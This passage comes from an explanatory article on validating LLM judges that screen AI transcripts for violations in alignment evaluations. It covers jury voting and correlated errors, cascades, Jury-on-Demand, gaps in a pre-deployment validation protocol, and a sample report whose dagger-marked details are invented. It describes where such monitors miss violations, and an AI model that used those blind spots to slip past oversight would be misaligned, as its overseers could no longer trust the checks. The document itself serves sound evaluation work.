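The team could also combine the two judges. Flagging a transcript when either judge does would catch 19 or 20 of the violations but raise 16 to 24 false alarms. Flagging only when both do would catch 13 or 14 and raise 0 to 8. Requiring agreement could beat judge A, but only if the two judges rarely flag the same harmless transcripts. The team can use its existing labels to check how often they do.

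Judges often make the same mistakes, however. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures how much this reduces the value of a jury. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, they are worth about this many independent judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth only 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, three judges would be worth 1.7, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and no voting rule could have recovered the right answer on those.

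*JuryProbe* (2026) addresses juries that accept false claims because their members miss the same errors. It identifies verdicts where this risk is high and sends them to be checked against evidence. For the transcript team, too, a unanimous pass doesn't prove that a transcript is harmless, so people should still read a sample of those transcripts.

A cheaper option is a cascade, in which an inexpensive judge handles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a stronger judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cascades gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers set the thresholds using the correct answers. The second judge mostly made the same mistakes as the first, so the main benefit of a cascade is its lower cost.

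The best case for a jury comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, who developed LLM Jury-on-Demand. Instead of giving every judge an equal vote, it chooses a jury for each item:

1. Compare each judge's past scores with human scores, and mark each one as close enough or not.
2. Train a separate model for each judge, task and criterion to predict when its score will be close, using features such as the text's length, complexity and topic.
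3. For a new item, select the judges with the highest predicted reliability.
4. Average their scores, giving more weight to the judges with the better predictions.

The researchers tested it with ten judges on summaries and on answers based on supplied documents. For whether answers stayed within those documents, the results were:

| Method | Kendall's τ with human scores |
|---|---|
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.68 |
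| All ten judges, weighted by regression | 0.65 |
| Best single judge | 0.63 |
| All ten judges, equal weights | 0.58 |

The equally weighted jury did worse than the best single judge because weaker judges lowered its performance. With regression weights, the jury did slightly better than the best single judge, and choosing a new jury for each item added another 0.03. However, on two of the datasets, Jury-on-Demand was not significantly better than gpt-oss-120b alone.

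Jury-on-Demand also requires many human labels, and its predictions transferred only partly to new subject areas. It did worst on long and complex answers, which is a concern for alignment evaluations because their transcripts can be very long. Li and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as answers got longer for all the judges they examined closely, so choosing a different jury can't fully solve the problem.

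With only 100 labels, the transcript team should start with its best single judge. A second judge is worth adding if it catches violations that the first one misses, or if the two raise different false alarms. A large jury makes sense only if the team has enough labels to weight its members and show that the combined verdict is better on new transcripts. Without weights, a bigger jury may only make a wrong result look more certain. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* warns that more data can also make a wrong ranking look more certain if the ranking treats all judges as equally reliable when they are not.

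### The Minimum Viable Validation Protocol

Norman and colleagues drew five checks to run before deployment from their large comparison of judges. Each check is useful, but none is enough for an alignment evaluation.

1. *Report Cohen's κ or Krippendorff's alpha as the main result, alongside raw agreement.* This exposes a judge that never flags anything. But judges A and B have almost the same κ, even though judge A misses six times as many violations.
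2. *Swap the order of the responses and measure position bias.* This applies only to pairwise judges, and the team should report the flip rate too.
3. *Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with caching disabled.* The temperature should instead match the one the team will actually use. Three runs also miss many unstable verdicts. If a judge flags a transcript 10% of the time, all three runs will agree in 73% of cases.
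4. *Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.* This can remove weak candidates, and it guards against the large rank shifts between benchmarks. It doesn't show whether a judge can apply the team's own rubric.
5. *If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10.* There is no reason to skip this check for less consistent judges. The limit is also generous, because a bias of 0.10 means that at least 20% of verdicts change when the order is swapped, if there are no ties.

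The protocol lacks human labels from the team's own task, separate error rates for violations and harmless transcripts, and uncertainty intervals. Without intervals, its pass marks can mislead. Suppose a team tests a judge on 100 pairs in both orders and finds a flip rate of 25% and a position bias of 0.08. The 95% interval for the bias is about 0.03 to 0.13, so the judge's true bias could be above or below the limit.

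The protocol also doesn't require another test after deployment, although Norman and colleagues describe their own results as a snapshot of five weeks in 2026.

### A one-page report for judge B

Yang and colleagues recommend that reports include results for subsets of the data, bias tests, estimates of how strongly errors are correlated, and logs that let others trace each verdict. The counts behind the error rates are just as important because readers can use them to calculate any other measure, but few of the published alignment evaluations provide them.

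The sample report below assumes the team has chosen judge B to find violations for human review. Details marked † are invented for illustration. The other values come from the worked example.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Selecting transcripts for human review. Not tested as a training signal. |
| Positive verdict | Violation |
| Judge | Example Model 2.1, version of 1 September 2026†; prompt 4†; rubric 2†; binary output; temperature 0†; parser 1.3† |
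| Human labels | 100 random transcripts, each labelled by two people† who hadn't seen the judge's verdicts†; κ between them 0.74†; a third person settled disagreements† |
| Counts | 19 violations caught, 1 missed; 16 false alarms, 64 harmless transcripts passed; no missing verdicts |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 (95% interval 0.76 to 0.99) |
| Specificity | 0.80 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.87) |
| Other measures | Raw agreement 83%, κ 0.59, J 0.75, precision 0.54 |
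| Expected workload | If 2% of transcripts contain violations, about 215 flags per 1,000 transcripts, 19 of them correct |
| Subgroups | Caught 13 of 13 violations in short conversations and 6 of 7 in long ones† |
| Repeated runs | Same verdict in all three runs for 96 of 100 transcripts†, with caching disabled† |
| Perturbation tests | Verdict unchanged after 95 of 100 neutral edits†; 46 of 50 inserted violations caught† |
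| Comparison with judge A | Judge B caught five violations that judge A missed, and judge A caught none that judge B missed†; p = 0.06 |
| Main limitations | Only 20 violations; the team used the same 100 transcripts to choose the judge, so its error rates may look slightly too good |
| Known weakness | Often flags refusals that quote the user's request† |
| Cost | $12 per 1,000 transcripts†, plus about 18 hours of human review at five minutes per flag |
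| Next check | Weekly rerun on the same 100 transcripts†; new human labels every three months† and after any change to the judge |
| Records | Verdicts, raw responses, prompts and parser code saved with the evaluation† |
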